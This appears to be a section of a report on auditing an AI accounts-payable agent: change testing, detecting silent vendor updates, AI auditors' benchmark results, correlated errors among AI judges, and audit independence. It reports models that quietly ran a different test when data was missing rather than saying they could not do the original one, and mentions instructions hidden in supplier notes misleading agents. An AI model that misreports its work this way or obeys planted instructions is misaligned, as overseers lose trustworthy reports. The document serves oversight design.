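COSO wants companies to reassess the risks before a significant change takes effect, including changes made by a vendor. The amount of new testing can depend on what the change could affect.

| Change | Example at the manufacturer | Sensible new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor moves the agent to a newer version | All saved test cases, then a new random sample of postings |
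| Prompt | Paul Dietz adds a sentence about confirmed delivery dates | All saved test cases, then a sample of partial deliveries |
| Threshold | The agent posts without review above a score of 90 instead of 95 | A sample of invoices that score between 90 and 95 |
| Tool | The agent becomes able to edit supplier records | Attempts to misuse the new tool, alone and with the existing ones |
| Supplier format | A supplier redesigns its invoice | That supplier's next few invoices |

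The threshold change needs the narrowest test, because it affects only invoices that people used to review. A new sentence in the prompt needs a wider test, since it may change how the model handles invoices the sentence doesn't mention.

A supplier can change the format of its documents without anyone at the company deciding on it. In one of COSO's examples, an AI tool read discount terms from suppliers' contracts. When a new template used unfamiliar wording, the tool recorded "no discount". The company then began flagging new templates automatically and reviewing all active suppliers every quarter.

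BDO advises auditors to consider change controls for the model, the data pipelines, the orchestration software and the agents, as well as for the ERP system. The vendor operates some of those controls, so the company's own list of approved changes will be incomplete.

#### Learning of a vendor's silent update

If a vendor's SOC 1 report covers a period that ended well before the date of management's assessment, the PCAOB requires the external auditor to ask management what has changed since. Management might know about a notice from the vendor, a new contract, changes in the data it receives from the service, or errors in the vendor's processing. Asking management won't reveal that the vendor replaced the model if nobody at the company noticed.

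A contract can require advance notice of updates, and the trace can record the name of the model that answered each request. However, something else may change while the name stays the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention software that silently loads a reduced set of rules and so is no longer the component its name and version suggest.

Rerunning a set of saved cases can reveal an unannounced change in an agent's behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer runs 200 old invoices through a test copy of its agent every Sunday, and the agent normally gives the approved answer on 97% of them. About six answers will differ in a typical week, and ordinary variation will usually keep the number between one and 11. If 18 differ one Sunday, someone should call the vendor. Investigating every difference would waste time, because a few are normal.

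The company can also monitor live invoices for shifts in the pattern of confidence scores, as COSO suggests. If 8% of invoices usually fall below the threshold and that share rises to 12% with the same suppliers, either the documents or the software has probably changed.

COSO describes a case in which a vendor updated its text-recognition software and an AI tool began to extract contract clauses less accurately. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. That was a quick response, but errors could have continued for up to three months before a quarterly check found them. A customer can restore an old version only if the vendor still offers it, which is worth settling in the contract.

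### Using AI to audit agents

People would need more than 1,500 hours a month to check all 18,400 unreviewed invoices at five minutes each. Auditors could use a fixed rule to check the quantities in seconds, but not to judge whether an email was a good enough reason to pay. An AI auditor could read every email, which is its main advantage over both people and rules.

Few internal audit departments use AI mainly to test controls. In April 2026, KPMG asked about 3,900 audit and risk leaders for their main use of AI in internal audit and related control work. Only 6% named testing whether controls operate, while 33% named research, planning and risk assessment.

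#### How well it works

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 tasks that firms usually give to junior external auditors. A model had to examine an invented company's records and complete a workpaper, the document in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 69% of attempts, and did so in all eight attempts for 44% of the tasks. On average it met 96% of the criteria, so most of its failed workpapers were largely right.

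The models also reviewed completed workpapers and corrected any errors they found. Opus 5.5 raised the number that passed from 13 of 45 to 28, and the other 17 still failed.

Some of the mistakes would be serious in an audit of a payables agent. Models checked the amounts customers owed against the client's own cash report instead of the bank statement. When the information for a test was missing, they sometimes ran a different test with the information they had, instead of reporting that they couldn't do the original one.

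The models typically took seven to 12 minutes per task, while the project's auditors estimated that a person would take two to 12 hours. The estimate excludes the time a senior auditor would need to review and correct the result. Huang and colleagues also found that the models wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and too little about what the evidence showed, which would slow that review.

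*EAIR* (2026) tested AI auditors on the records of other agents. With a short free-text prompt, one AI auditor produced 87 findings, but only 42 had evidence that a reader could fully trace to an existing step and an exact quotation. In other runs, which used a required format and automatic checks, a reader could trace 95% or more of the individual pieces of evidence. An audit department should therefore have software reject any finding whose quotation isn't in the record. This check takes little computation, but it can't show that the auditor drew the right conclusion.

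#### Shared errors

An AI auditor, like agents that check each other, may make the same errors as the agent it audits, even if it uses a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

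The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

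Suppose the manufacturer's agent mishandles 10% of difficult invoices and an AI auditor misjudges 10% of them too. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 10 of every 1,000 such invoices. With a correlation of 0.56, both would fail on about 60. Nobody has measured this correlation for audits of payables agents, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

A panel equivalent to more independent judges can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tried a panel of 11 that added smaller models. It was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

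When a company runs its payables agent on a cheap model and audits it with a better one, the audit may overstate the agent's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges did this with models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The audit department should therefore check the AI auditor's results against answers that people have worked out independently. The sample has to include postings that the AI auditor passed, because checking only the ones it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

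#### The independence of internal audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how an audit by a second agent can look more independent than it is. In their hypothetical case, an agent performs three-way matches, and internal audit checks its work with a second agent, which comes from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They grade the audit on three points: who controls the auditor, which components the two agents share, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. This audit gets zero because the agents share a model family, even though a separate team runs the second one.

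Ghanem and Al-Bander contrast this design with one in which an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed program for the match, and records that nobody can secretly alter. The program would catch a duplicate invoice with changed payee details every time. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note could still mislead both models, but that would be less likely. The grades come from reasoning about the designs, neither of which they tested in practice.

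Internal auditors can also lose their independence by helping to design the controls. KPMG, which sells this kind of advice, wants internal audit to become a "controls adviser" that helps design and automate controls. Sue King, a KPMG partner, argues that the finance department should analyse all of its own transactions, so that internal audit has less need to build "a beautiful testing machine".

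Early advice is valuable because an auditor who sees the plan for a payables agent can ask for the necessary records before the agent posts anything. But if internal auditors write the manufacturer's rule on partial deliveries, they may later overlook a gap in it for the same reason they left it there. The 12-month presumption in the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards is another reason to have someone else, such as an outside firm, test the rule.

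An audit tool can create the same conflict gradually. Suppose internal audit builds an AI tool that reads the agent's postings every night, and finance starts waiting for its results before releasing payments. Finance now depends on the tool to prevent wrong payments, so internal audit is operating a control it is supposed to check. The manufacturer should transfer the tool to finance and let internal audit test it with separate cases.

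Internal auditors can avoid most of this by explaining what evidence they will need and pointing out risks in a proposed design, while management chooses and runs the controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also require the audit opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it, no matter how much of the testing an AI did.
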